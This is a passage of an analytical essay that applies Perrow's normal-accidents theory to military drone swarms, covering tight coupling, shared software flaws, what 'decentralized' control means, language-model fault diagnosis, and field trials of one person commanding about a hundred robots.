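A commander might need ten seconds to notice the trouble, understand it and give an order, and even that is optimistic. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots took eleven seconds to identify the fault, according to Scharre, though they were sitting at the controls of a single aircraft. They then misread what the aircraft was doing, and it crashed.

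In July 2023, wind stronger than the drones could handle pushed them out of position during a light show in Melbourne. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), 45 drones showed errors 15 seconds after the first ones took off. The pilot tried to order the drones to hold position, but the order failed because none were selected on the screen. By the time the pilot sent a working order, a little over a minute after those errors appeared, more than half the drones were reporting errors. The operator eventually lost 427 of the 500. The screen had displayed the wind speed throughout, but the pilot did not know about that display. Drones in a light show do not respond to one another, so the case does not show how a disturbance spreads through a swarm. It does suggest that assuming a commander can respond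 within ten seconds is optimistic.

The 1.8 seconds is also a limiting case, since it assumes that each drone passes the disturbance on as soon as a message arrives. The disturbance would spread more slowly if each drone reacted only to its neighbour's movement. The drones that Verdoucq and colleagues used took about 1.1 seconds to complete roughly two-thirds of a commanded move. If every drone waited that long before reacting, the disturbance would take about 20 seconds to cross the grid, and the commander would have time to intervene.

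Starlings fall between the two. For *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings* (2013), Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues filmed twelve flocks as they turned. Each turn began with a few neighbouring birds and crossed the flock at 10 to 20 metres per second. With drones ten metres apart, the grid measures 127 metres corner to corner, so a turn moving at that speed would take between six and thirteen seconds to cross it.

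The speed of a disturbance is only part of the problem, because it may also fade or grow as it travels. Engineers call a line of vehicles "string stable" if no disturbance grows as it passes along the line. *String stability of energy-saving aircraft formations* (2021) explains that without this property some disturbances grow exponentially. The rules the drones follow can therefore make a large difference. Suppose one drone is ten metres out of place and the error travels along a single chain of 18 steps. If each drone passes on 80% of the error it receives, the last drone moves about 18 centimetres. If each passes on 110%, the last one would have to move more than 55 metres, and drones would collide long before that.

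Good rules can strongly damp disturbances. In *Safety-Critical Formation Control of Non-Holonomic Multi-Robot Systems in Communication-Limited Environments* (2024), engineers made the speed of a leading robot oscillate by 0.415 metres per second. The two robots behind it oscillated by 0.12 and the last one by 0.035, so each step passed on less than a third of the oscillation. Disturbances are harder to damp in a grid than in a line because they travel in two directions. Qiu, Liu and colleagues studied this problem for road vehicles in *A Cooperative Implementation of Mesh Stability in Vehicular Platoons* (2026) and found that messages between vehicles made control much better than onboard sensors alone. The messages that spread a fault quickly through a swarm may therefore also help the swarm absorb it.

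Damping can also weaken useful responses, though. Attanasi and colleagues found that turns crossed starling flocks almost without weakening, whereas the standard models predict that a turn slows down and dies out. In those models each bird aligns with its neighbours, as in Reynolds's rule for animated flocks. Rapid, undamped turning presumably helps starlings escape falcons. It would also help drones dodge an attack together, but a flock that passes on a useful turn so faithfully may pass on a mistaken one too. Similarly, Verdoucq and colleagues concluded from their own flights that the settings that made their swarm most responsive to an intruder also made it more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in the environment. Armed forces can choose rules that loosen the coupling, but they may not want to make their swarms less responsive.

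If waves leave two minutes apart and something visibly goes wrong as the first sets off, a commander who needs ten seconds to react has 110 seconds left to cancel the second. Even a delay as long as the one in Melbourne would have left most of a minute. Pausing is less useful once drones are in the air. The Melbourne drones could hover on command, but sending them all home at once would probably have caused collisions. At a show in Orlando in December 2024, the operators had failed to send a file with the final flight paths to the 500 drones, and some collided. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* records that the pilot judged it safest for the audience to let the remaining drones finish.

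### Coupling through shared software

Drones can also fail together without affecting one another, if they all carry the same flaw. Suppose each of the hundred drones has a 1% chance of misidentifying its target. The average number of errors per mission is one, whether the errors are independent or all come from a single flaw in the software. The distribution of those errors is completely different:

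| | Independent errors | One fully shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no drone errs | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more err | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all hundred err | Practically zero | 1% |

The swarm with the shared flaw would complete 99 missions in 100 without a mistake, while the other swarm would make at least one mistake in almost two missions out of three. Tests of single drones would not reveal the difference, since each drone errs 1% of the time in both swarms. Engineers would have to expose many drones to the same conditions and see whether they fail together. Real swarms probably lie between these two cases, and even a small shared risk matters. If a tenth of each drone's risk came from a common cause, all hundred would err together in about one mission in a thousand.

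Scharre regards vulnerability to common-mode failure as a major difference between autonomous weapons and people. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas a software flaw is likely to be present in every identical weapon. He recounts how eight F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. An outside event can also cause a common-mode failure. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the nuclear plant's 13 backup generators because they were in low-lying places.

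Strictly speaking, a shared flaw does not couple the drones, because one drone's failure does not cause another's. But the drones all fail at once, so for the commander the result is much the same as extremely tight coupling.

One possible remedy is to make the drones different. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on mixed swarms and concludes that they are more resilient, because whatever disables one of several identical drones is likely to affect the others in the same way. But identical drones are easier to coordinate and cheaper to replace. The review also counts a swarm as mixed if its drones have the same hardware but different roles. Different roles would not help against a flaw in target recognition if they all used the same recognition software.

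Sending drones in waves helps more against a shared flaw than against a disturbance in formation. If the commander sends four waves of twenty-five, two minutes apart, a shared flaw that appears in the first wave is a strong warning about the other three. But the commander has to find out in time, and a wrong target is much harder to notice than a formation falling apart. Scharre notes that the crew of Apollo 13 and their ground controllers took 17 minutes to trace the source of their strange instrument readings, and by then all four waves would be in the air.

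### The case that swarms are loosely coupled

Advocates can reply that a swarm's main attraction is that it has spare drones, simple rules, and no central part whose loss would stop the rest. On this view, a swarm is closer to Perrow's web than to a reactor.

Much of the evidence supports this. In Horaira's simulations at normal difficulty, the swarm restored its pattern in 96 to 100% of runs after silently losing half its drones, and the same controller worked with 300 drones. Horaira also kept collision avoidance separate from the claiming of places, so a wrong claim could not by itself cause a crash. Drones overlapped in only 5 of 21,088 runs. In flight tests of *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open-source drone platform, six drones flew towards random points on a small circle for about two hours in total without a collision, even though messages were delayed and some were lost. Verdoucq and colleagues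 repeatedly sent an extra drone into the middle of their swarm, and the swarm regained good order within five or six seconds.

This evidence is persuasive about lost drones, and it probably settles the matter for dividing up tasks. But a lost drone is the easiest failure for a swarm to absorb, because it stops sending messages and its place becomes free. A drone still flying with a wrong estimate of its position is harder to deal with, since in a scheme like Horaira's it would presumably keep renewing its claim to a place it did not occupy. Horaira's proof that drones cannot collide holds only while each has enough room to move, a condition that can fail in dense jams. Spare drones make such jams more likely if they fly in the same space, and they offer no protection against a flaw that all the drones share.

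The simplicity of the rules is a weaker argument against calling a swarm complex. Verdoucq and colleagues needed only two numbers to produce sharply different group states, and in simulation the transition between them was sharper with twenty drones than with ten. Simple rules make each drone easier to understand, but they do not guarantee that the group behaves simply.

Perrow gave each system a single position on his chart, but a swarm does not really have one. The three-drone teams that Ukraine uses have few interactions and little formation to disturb, so they probably fall outside the dangerous cell for complex, tightly coupled systems, at least until a weapon is released. A hundred identical drones flying close together fall inside it during the seconds after something goes wrong, even if the next wave is still on the ground and its commander has plenty of time to think.

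## Whether swarm algorithms are the decentralized control Perrow meant

In the seconds after something goes wrong in a dense swarm, only the onboard software can respond in time, and each drone sets its own movements without waiting for headquarters. This may not be the decentralized control Perrow prescribed for complex systems, although an advocate of swarms could argue that it is. Engineers usually use "decentralized" to mean that no single computer runs the group, while Perrow was writing about who has the discretion to act on what they see.

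### Four questions in one word

Calling a swarm decentralized can be an answer to any of four questions:

- Where does the computing happen?
- Who has which information?
- Who may depart from the plan?
- Who wrote the rules?

Computing and information can be decentralized while authority stays centralized. Suppose a bank puts a computer in every branch, and each computer approves or refuses loans by a formula from head office. The branches do all the computing and have all the information about their customers, but branch managers have no say in who gets a loan.

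Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) describes four ways of coordinating a swarm, from the most centralized to the least. Under centralized control, the drones send what they sense to one planner, which gives each of them a task. Under hierarchical control, "squad" leaders direct small groups and take direction from controllers above them. In coordination by consensus, drones exchange messages until they converge on a solution, by voting or by bidding for jobs in an auction. In emergent coordination, each drone reacts to the others, as birds do in a flock.

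Scharre explains that a central planner or a hierarchy can find a good solution quickly, but only if the radio links can carry a lot of data. Voting and bidding require less data. Emergent coordination can work without messages if the drones watch one another, so jamming their radios does not stop it. However, such a swarm may need several attempts to find the best solution, and its specific actions are harder to predict. These methods differ mostly in where the computing happens and how information travels.

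The table lists the answers to all four questions for a light show (a rigid form of centralized control), a leader with followers (the simplest hierarchy), and the two less centralized methods.

| | Light show | Leader and followers | Voting or bidding | Flocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where does the computing happen?** | A central computer works out every path, and each drone steers along its own | The leader plans the route, and each follower works out how to keep its place | All the drones share it, in rounds of messages | Each drone does its own |
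| **Who has which information?** | The central computer has the whole plan, and each drone has its own part | The leader has the route, and the followers have the leader's position | Each drone has its own observations and the others' bids or votes | Each drone has the positions and speeds of its near neighbours |
| **Who may depart from the plan?** | The pilot | The leader, within its programmed limits | The group may reassign jobs, but no drone may abandon the procedure | There is no group plan, and no drone may abandon the formula |
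| **Who wrote the rules?** | Engineers and choreographers, before take-off | Engineers, before take-off | Engineers, before take-off | Engineers, before take-off |

From the light show to the flock, computing and information are increasingly spread among the drones, but who writes the rules hardly changes. Bidding gives the group some freedom, since a drone with a weak battery can bid low and leave a long flight to another. But no drone can reject bidding when it suits the situation badly. Even in flocking, which looks like the freest method because nobody plans the group's path, a formula and its inputs fully determine each drone's next velocity.

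David Marquet, a retired US Navy captain, describes centralization as "pushing information to authority" and decentralization as "pushing authority to information" (quoted in *You centralize so that you can decentralize*, a 2025 post on the management blog Leadership Reverie). A flocking algorithm moves the calculation to the information, but whoever wrote the formula keeps the authority to decide how to respond.

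### What Perrow wanted from people on the spot

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow described the discretion that decentralized control would give operators: they could diagnose problems themselves, disregard the manual, and act without orders from remote authorities who had no daily experience of the system. He contrasted this with unquestioning obedience to orders from above, including "orders in the procedures manual." On that reading, a swarm algorithm is a form of central control, because it works like a procedures manual that the drones cannot disregard.

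Perrow's examples show why operators needed this freedom. At Three Mile Island, the staff used two pumps to keep the coolant moving, although neither was designed to cool a reactor core. Radiation soon ruined one, but the other ran for days, until the water could circulate without it. In chemical plants, Perrow found operators overriding the automatic system and shutting down the affected parts by hand. In both cases, people had some idea of what was wrong, so they used equipment in ways its designers had not planned.

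Perrow (1982), in *Organizational Context of Human Factors*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, connected this freedom to the kind of work people do. Routine work suits a centralized structure, in which people follow rules. Nonroutine work requires high discretion wherever unprogrammed decisions arise, and the people making them need extensive knowledge. By this classification, a fixed swarm algorithm suits routine work, whereas handling the failures that concerned Perrow is extremely nonroutine.

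The argument that swarms fail Perrow's test can now be set out in steps:

1. Complex systems need decentralized control because people on the spot have the best chance of understanding an unforeseen failure.
2. A fixed rule responds only to the inputs its designers chose, in the ways they chose.
3. When failures combine in a way the designers did not foresee, the drone therefore applies the same rule as on any other day, whether or not it fits.
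4. Copying the rule to a hundred drones multiplies the number of places where it runs, but adds no understanding of the failure.

Suppose the drone beside the pylon in the valley has a camera, which shows its right-hand neighbour ten metres away while the neighbour's message gives twenty. A pilot who saw this would wonder which figure was wrong. The flocking formula uses the reported position and has no step for questioning it. Engineers could add a step that compares the two figures, and probably would after such a crash, but then the engineers would have understood the fault, not the drone.

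Scharre is more optimistic about simple rules. When the parachute drop over Normandy on D-Day went wrong, the Germans found the small groups of scattered soldiers nearly impossible to counter. Scharre suggests that an instruction as simple as heading for the gunfire and shooting anyone in a different uniform can be enough. But the instruction could be that short because the soldiers also used their own judgment. They could recognise a comrade who had lost his jacket, or a German trying to surrender, without a rule for either, while a drone would have only the instruction to follow.

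The people who write the rules may also be slow to learn that a rule is wrong. Perrow observed in 1982 that design engineers rarely experience the consequences of a poor design, because the operators bear them. In one of his examples, a radio receiver for a new Boeing airliner was nearly final when a specialist in how people use equipment complained that its knobs were very hard to turn. The designers did not accept that there was a problem until the specialist measured the force needed to turn the knobs on three other Boeing aircraft. A flaw that appears only when drones fly close together in strong wind would probably be harder to demonstrate than a stiff knob, so it could remain in the software for a long time.

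### Delegation through rules set at the top

Perrow had already explained how an organization can look decentralized while its leaders keep control. His 1977 paper *The Bureaucratic Paradox* argued that an efficient organization is both centralized and decentralized. Leadership Reverie's *The bureaucracy paradox* (2022) recounts its main example, a fictional manager named Able who supervises 20 people closely. Every decision has to wait for Able, morale is low, and people keep leaving. A consultant recommends adding two assistant supervisors. Able fears more red tape, but the new layer makes close supervision impossible, so Able has to delegate to the assistants, who delegate to the people below them, and the department improves. Perrow concluded, "You decentralize, we might say, by centralizing."

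Able can give up direct control if the people below will decide roughly as Able would want. Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, drew on the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon to describe how leaders arrange this. People have limited time, information and reasoning power, so they tend to follow precedent and take the first acceptable option. Leaders therefore don't need to give direct orders if they control the decision premises, meaning the goals, rules and assumptions behind people's local decisions. A company that wants its sales staff to look after steady customers instead of chasing volume can change how it calculates their bonus. Perrow noted that subordinates then appear to be deciding, when their superiors have only switched them to a different set of alternatives. In 1982 he cited the 1977 paper for the same technique.

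A swarm algorithm takes the centralizing of decision premises about as far as it can go. A flocking drone's premises are the weights on separation, alignment and cohesion, the definition of a neighbour, and the assumption that neighbours report their positions correctly. Identical drones all share these premises and have no others. The swarm's computing is therefore decentralized, but its decision premises are highly centralized. SINTEF classes drilled emergency responses as centralization, which leads to the same conclusion.

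This argument might seem too broad, because its premises would disqualify most human operators as well as drones. The operators at Three Mile Island were also following their training when they cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow thought that operators in such cases were reasoning sensibly from a wrong picture of the situation, which they had formed almost without noticing. A drone with the wrong position for its neighbour is in much the same state.

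The difference is that people can sometimes notice that a premise is false and drop it. The new arrival who saved the rest of the core did so, but only after other people had made mistakes for two hours. Perrow wrote in his 1982 report that people accept rules if the rules make sense, if somebody changes them when necessary, and if they can ask for guidance in novel situations. A salesperson whose bonus rewards something foolish can call head office. A drone can ask for guidance only if its designers wrote a rule that detects the need, and the most dangerous situations are those for which they wrote none. So the difference between drones and people is one of degree, but it is greatest in the circumstances that Perrow's theory is about.

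The 1977 paper also seems to contradict Perrow's later doubt that a risky system can have both centralized and decentralized control. The two views are compatible if delegation through premises works only while the premises hold. Able's department handled information services, where correcting a poor decision could wait until Monday. In a reactor, people may have to discard those premises within minutes while still acting together.

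A swarm algorithm, though, gives a swarm only part of Perrow's centralized control. The engineers who chose the weights could not see the valley, the pylon or the faulty receiver. Their rules give the swarm the fast, uniform response that central control is supposed to provide, but not the complete view that Perrow also expected from the top. If the swarm is to have that view, it has to come from somewhere else, presumably the commander.

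### Correcting a disturbance without understanding it

The strongest reply for swarms is that recovery may not require understanding what went wrong. A thermostat keeps a room warm without any information about why the room got cold. If simple feedback can restore a swarm in the same way, Perrow's reason for wanting people on the spot is much weaker.

Suppose five drones fly in a line at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, and the one at 20 is lost. The drones at the ends hold their places, and at each step the inner ones move to the midpoint between their neighbours. The drone at 10 now has neighbours at 0 and 30, so it moves to 15, while the drone at 30 moves to 25. Both have gone too far, so at the next step they move back to 12.5 and 27.5, and then to 13.75 and 26.25. Each step halves the error, and the two drones settle at about 13.3 and 26.7 metres, which leaves three equal gaps. The rule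 would close the line in the same way after a flat battery, a broken propeller or a collision with a bird.

This is an advantage, and it fits the argument of Dulac and colleagues that engineers can limit harm without listing every cause. But this feedback works only when the right response is the same whatever the cause. Suppose radio jamming brought down the drone at 20 metres and reaches eight metres to either side of that point. The drones at 10 and 30 metres are outside it. When they close the gap, they settle less than seven metres from the centre, inside the jamming, and the swarm may lose them too. To avoid this, a drone would need a little understanding of what happened, enough to distinguish a neighbour that broke down from one that flew into something dangerous.

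Engineers can design feedback to handle false information as well as missing drones. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes robots that get their data from a leader robot through other robots. Before any fault occurs, a program works out backup paths from each robot to the leader. Each robot then samples data from its usual source and the backups, and compares the averages and scatter of the samples. If the usual source looks faulty, the robot can switch to a backup without finding out whether the cause is a loose wire or a software error. A timer stops it from switching back and forth too quickly.

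With a check like this, the drone beside the pylon might have ignored its neighbour's false position. The check is general, but it still depends on the designers having foreseen the form of trouble, in which one source disagrees with others that are sound. If the leader has the wrong position, or all the drones share a faulty map, every path carries the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to detect and the common-mode failure would get through. The backup paths are an example of the designed-in buffers that tightly coupled systems depend on, and they considerably reduce the number of failures that need a diagnosis. They do not help with the failures that still need one, which were the subject of Perrow's argument for local discretion.

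### Drones that might diagnose a fault

Two newer kinds of software could change the argument because neither is a short rule that an engineer wrote. With the first, the learned policy, a computer develops a rule for choosing actions through training, often by trial and error in simulation. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of how drones divide and carry out tasks, describes drones that learn both which actions are good for themselves and how their actions affect others nearby.

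A learned policy can respond sensibly to a situation that no engineer listed, provided it resembles something in the training. This weakens the claim that a rule covers only what its designers foresaw. But the designers still choose the training goal and situations, and if every drone carries the same policy, the decision premises are as uniform as before. They are also harder to inspect, because they are no longer three weights that someone can read. A learned policy is probably more like a much richer manual than an operator who can set the manual aside.

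Language models come closer to what Perrow wanted because they can reason in words about unfamiliar problems. In *RALLY* (2025), a language model drafts an intention for each drone from its observations, its role and the threats around it. After the drones communicate with their neighbours, the model revises the intention so that the group converges, and the program turns the result into a numerical goal, such as a region to head for. This puts more judgement into each drone's choice of goal than a flocking formula does, but the system outputs only a destination, without explaining what has gone wrong.

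*A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025) deals with diagnosis more directly. It explains that a simulation running alongside a robot can show at once when the robot stops behaving as expected, but that classical methods cannot then suggest a cause that their models leave out. Its system uses language models to suggest causes, drawing on past cases that people have confirmed. This is close to Perrow's problem, because the instruments show that something is wrong but nobody has planned for the cause.

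*A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026) tested how well language models diagnose faults. The researchers gave a simulated underwater vehicle a hidden shift in its centre of gravity and asked several models for likely causes, using three versions of the instructions.

| Model | True cause among its first three suggestions | True cause as its first suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85–90% | 43–75% |
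| Nemotron Nano 12B | 60–78% | 20–30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 30–42% | 8–13% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10–28% | 0–5% |

GPT-5.5's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that software can never work out a hidden fault. Stronger models have appeared since, so its score is better read as a minimum for what software can do than as a limit. But the test used only one kind of fault, and the models could consult an engineering reference, which made the task easier than explaining a fault that no reference covers.

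The other three models are small enough for the researchers to run locally. A drone cut off by jamming would need a model on board, and *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* notes that small drones have tight limits on computing, energy and weight. If drones instead send their problems to a large model in a distant data centre, the swarm is again moving information to a central authority, over a link that an enemy can jam. Even the best of the small models put the true cause first in less than a third of trials, so a drone that acted on its first idea would usually be wrong. Small models will probably improve, so this is more a weakness of present equipment than an objection in principle.

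A correct diagnosis also has to lead to a good recovery. *DynaHMRC* (2026) describes a team of different robots that use language models to plan and divide up their work without a central planner. In real-world trials, their planning errors included choosing the wrong target, repeating outdated actions, and recovering badly after feedback about a failure. Robots are given discretion so that they can handle the unexpected, and the last two errors are failures to do that. The trials were also slow. The system allowed the robots up to 120 seconds to carry out each decision, a deliberately cautious limit for machines that move about and pick things up. The trials therefore did not test planning at the pace of a dense formation, though the limit does not measure how fast a drone could reason.

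### What discretion would cost

If these limits disappeared and each drone could diagnose a new fault and depart from its rules when it had good reason, the swarm would have something much closer to Perrow's decentralized control. But tight coupling requires a fast response that the other parts of the system can rely on, and each drone's neighbours rely on it to follow the rules.

Two drones meeting head-on show how discretion can cause collisions. They pass safely if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. If one swerves right and the other left, they move to the same side and collide. Suppose each drone may swerve left when it sees a reason to, and does so independently in 5% of encounters. The chance that exactly one swerves left, causing a collision, is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. These collisions happen even if each drone has a good reason to swerve left, such as a cable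 on its right. A fixed rule of always swerving right would fail only when the cable was there.

People have made this mistake at sea. *Normal Accidents* describes "noncollision course collisions", in which ships that were about to pass each other safely at night suddenly turned and collided. Perrow found that the mariners usually had quite reasonable explanations. Small failures had given them a wrong picture of the situation, and they acted sensibly on it. In those cases, the discretion given to the people on the spot caused the accident.

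Drones could tell one another what they intend before they act, as they do in *RALLY*. That would prevent many clashes, but it takes time and working radio links, and agreement can suppress the insight that discretion is meant to allow. If one drone has correctly worked out that a neighbour's position reports are false, and four others have noticed nothing odd, a simple vote would overrule the drone that is right. Giving every drone the same language model would make their independent choices more alike, but it would also make them all likely to reach the same wrong diagnosis. Different models would reduce that danger but make the drones harder for one another to predict.

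Designers can avoid part of the problem by allowing discretion only where there is time for it. The study of underwater diagnostics observes that many systems already use the language model as a planner and leave moment-to-moment control to conventional software. A drone built this way could choose its own task and still follow the common rule when it swerves. This should work well for faults confined to the slower planning layer, such as a target that has moved or a drone that can no longer carry its load.

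In the valley example, one drone's faulty receiver also pushes the drone beside the pylon off course. With the weights used earlier, and if its neighbours hold their course, that drone drifts five metres in about five seconds. A good onboard model might well work out within that time that the neighbour's receiver is faulty. But the false position enters through the formation rule, so a planner that can only choose destinations could not act on that diagnosis. To save the drone, the model would need permission to overrule the rule that keeps the drones apart, and the head-on encounter is a good reason for engineers to refuse it.

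## Whether a human commander can supply centralized control

If engineers refuse to let a drone overrule its own collision rule, someone outside the formation, here the human commander, has to notice when the rule is causing harm. Perrow wanted a tightly coupled system to have a centre that sees the whole system, responds quickly and gives one coordinated order. The onboard software responds quickly but can't see the whole swarm, so the commander has to see it and, when the software is wrong, give an order that corrects it in time.

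Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) point out in their survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* that a person can recognise mistakes in the software, know things that the robots cannot sense, and tell them when the goal changes. The officer in the valley example might have a map that shows the pylon, but also needs a way to pass that knowledge on to a hundred drones.

### Four ways to direct a swarm

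Steering the drones one at a time is hopeless. If each needed five seconds of attention every minute, one person could look after at most twelve. Swarm command therefore relies on orders that take the same effort for ten drones as for a hundred. Kolling and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

| Method | What the commander does | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | Picks a ready-made algorithm from a library | Tells the drones to stop searching and gather at the valley's mouth |
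| Change a setting | Alters a number in the algorithm that is running | Raises the weight on separation so that the drones spread out |
| Steer a leader | Directs one or a few drones, and the others react to them | Flies one drone around the pylon so that its neighbours follow |
| Alter the area | Marks a zone, or places a virtual beacon that nearby drones respond to | Marks the pylon as a place to avoid |

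Choosing a behaviour puts little load on the radio link, and beginners seem to manage it best. In one comparison, untrained people did better at a foraging task by choosing behaviours than by placing beacons. But engineers write the library of behaviours beforehand, so a commander facing a fault that nobody foresaw can only pick from behaviours designed for other situations, much as Perrow's subordinates chose from alternatives that their superiors had set.

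Changing a setting looks more flexible, but its effects are indirect. In the outdoor flights near Bordeaux, a modest change in how strongly the drones aligned with one another switched the group from milling about to flying in one direction. A commander who adjusted such a setting in an emergency could easily cause group behaviour they did not intend. Kolling and colleagues found that engineers mostly choose settings at the design stage, and that nobody had studied in detail how well operators choose them.

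Steering a leader gives the most precise control, but it needs a fast radio link and a practised operator. Oktenli notes in a Lieber Institute article that if an enemy misleads the leader, every follower inherits the error. Kolling and colleagues describe experiments in which people had better control when the robots recognised the leader and copied its heading than when the leader merely shifted the average that its neighbours followed. Shifting the average worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors.

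Orders about an area stay in force without further attention, and the drones keep following their usual rules. Such orders can also reach very large groups. In one simulation, operators used virtual scent trails to direct up to 50,000 robots.

A commander can give a coordinated order to any number of drones if they are all to do much the same thing, but real missions usually require the swarm to split. With five groups of twenty, the commander has to manage five sets of orders, which is still feasible if the groups keep apart. If they can get in one another's way, the commander also has to consider each pair of groups. Five groups make ten pairs, and ten groups make 45. Kolling and colleagues warn that in the worst case the commander's effort grows faster than the number of groups.

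### Orders that come too early

It is sometimes better for a commander to wait until a swarm has settled after one order before giving the next. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence."

Suppose a swarm is 100 metres wide and its commander orders it to widen to 200. The gap between its current width and the ordered width halves every five seconds. The commander immediately decides that 160 metres would be enough. If the new order goes out at once, the swarm has 60 metres to go and takes about 30 seconds to come within a metre of that width. If the commander waits 6.6 seconds, the swarm has already reached 160 metres, and the new order stops it there. Waiting helps because the swarm moves faster towards a distant goal than towards a near one. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that such cases exist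 for a class of systems with simple, linear behaviour. They also gave a method for calculating the best moment to send the order, and recommended that software do this for operators, who are poor at estimating it.

An early order can also break a swarm apart. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to guide 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area containing 40 hidden targets. At least six robots had to detect a target together for it to count as found, so a scattered swarm found little. Each robot misread every new heading by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging its heading every two seconds with those of neighbours within its four-metre sensing range.

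With these numbers, a swarm can split quickly. If two robots three metres apart misread an order by 30 degrees in opposite directions, they separate at half a metre per second. After two seconds they are at the limit of each other's sensor range. Every new heading order causes such errors again, and the robots need several rounds of averaging to remove them.

Each participant did the task under three conditions. Two of them had a ten-second delay each way, so people saw the result of an order only after 20 seconds. In one of those two, the screen also showed the robots' predicted positions.

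| Average per participant | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The measure in the last row falls to zero when a swarm splits into separate groups and rises as the robots form more links with each other. People who had to wait gave fewer orders and their swarms held together better, which Walker and colleagues count as support for neglect benevolence. But the people with no delay found the most targets. The experiment therefore shows that patience helps a swarm stay together, but not that patient commanders do better overall. Kolling and colleagues, from the same research group, make a stronger claim, citing a search experiment in which operators who gave frequent commands performed worse.

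People can learn to time their orders. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants who practised changing a swarm's shape came close to the best timing, and displays showing how far the robots were from agreement could help them. But they were learning how a healthy swarm settles. A commander facing a new kind of fault has had no practice with it and must time orders when the swarm is least settled.

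The swarm near Bordeaux regained good order within five or six seconds of an intrusion, so a commander who needs ten seconds to respond would have had nothing to correct. If the swarm had not recovered, the commander's order would have reached drones that were already scattering, when a new heading is most likely to scatter them further. An order to stop is probably safer then than an order to turn, because hovering drones need room but do not need to agree on a direction.

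### One person and a hundred vehicles

The largest field trials of swarm command were part of OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of 250 or more robots in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude without qualification that one person can. They studied one of the programme's two teams at its final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. On the main days, a single commander had 81 to 93 real aerial and ground vehicles, plus 30 or more simulated ones.

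The commander could not see the vehicles directly, but wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them moving through a model of the town. The swarm had to search the buildings for printed tags, which stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and intelligence, and use what it learned to find and secure an important target. The commander mostly chose behaviours, such as surveying a particular building. A central program called the dispatcher then picked suitable vehicles and sent them instructions, and each vehicle planned its own route.

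Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload with a microphone, a noise meter, and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100, where 60 or more meant overload. Of the 12,181 estimates from twelve shifts, 377, or about 3%, were in the overload range. Eight of the shifts included at least one overload.

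This is good evidence that one person can direct a hundred vehicles on an ordinary day. It says less about accidents, because an average over many hours hides the few minutes that would matter in one. The worst periods were these:

| Period | Overload |
|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes, with official visitors watching | 70 of 432 estimates (16%) |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 57 of 1,216 estimates (5%), including one stretch of 3 minutes 35 seconds |
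| 17 November, during network failures | One stretch of 4 minutes 15 seconds, the longest of the exercise |

On 16 November the team launched as many vehicles as it could at once, and many blocked one another over the launch area. The commander would normally have let the vehicles clear the jam themselves but, with visitors watching, stepped in early, and the workload rose.

The next day, repeated network failures forced the team to keep restarting the system, and the longest overload came while the commander was trying to give orders during these failures. Later in the shift, the team launched its vehicles in the strongest gusts it had flown in, and some of the older drones began falling out of the sky almost immediately. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, so the order for the remaining older drones to return did not go out until about six minutes after the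 launch. The commander had lost the overall view of the swarm and the ability to respond when the swarm needed them.

The commanders' own accounts also suggest that the workload is manageable as long as the automation works. One commander felt "red lined" when the automated dispatcher could not be trusted to choose vehicles because it had been mixing real drones with simulated ones. A real drone launched by mistake could have injured the safety crew, so the commander had to pick out vehicles one by one, which is impossible with a hundred vehicles.

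The workload measurements could be too high or too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the total, from a model of a different task. Stress raises the heart rate, which seems to have inflated the measured physical workload. The commander who was overloaded most often did not feel that this had harmed performance. The study measured how hard the commanders worked, not how good their decisions were.

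A ratio of one operator to a hundred drones also makes the system look somewhat better than it is. Other people swapped batteries, watched for danger in the field, ran the dispatcher and told the commander which task came next. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and helped build the system. The printed tags were easy for software to recognise, and Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could add to the workload.

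Adding a second commander had mixed results. On the last day, the programme's two teams each took half of the town, and the two commanders split their team's half between them, with 110 vehicles deployed. One found the work easier, trusting the other to look after the rest of that half. The other found it harder, because they had to talk more and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary.

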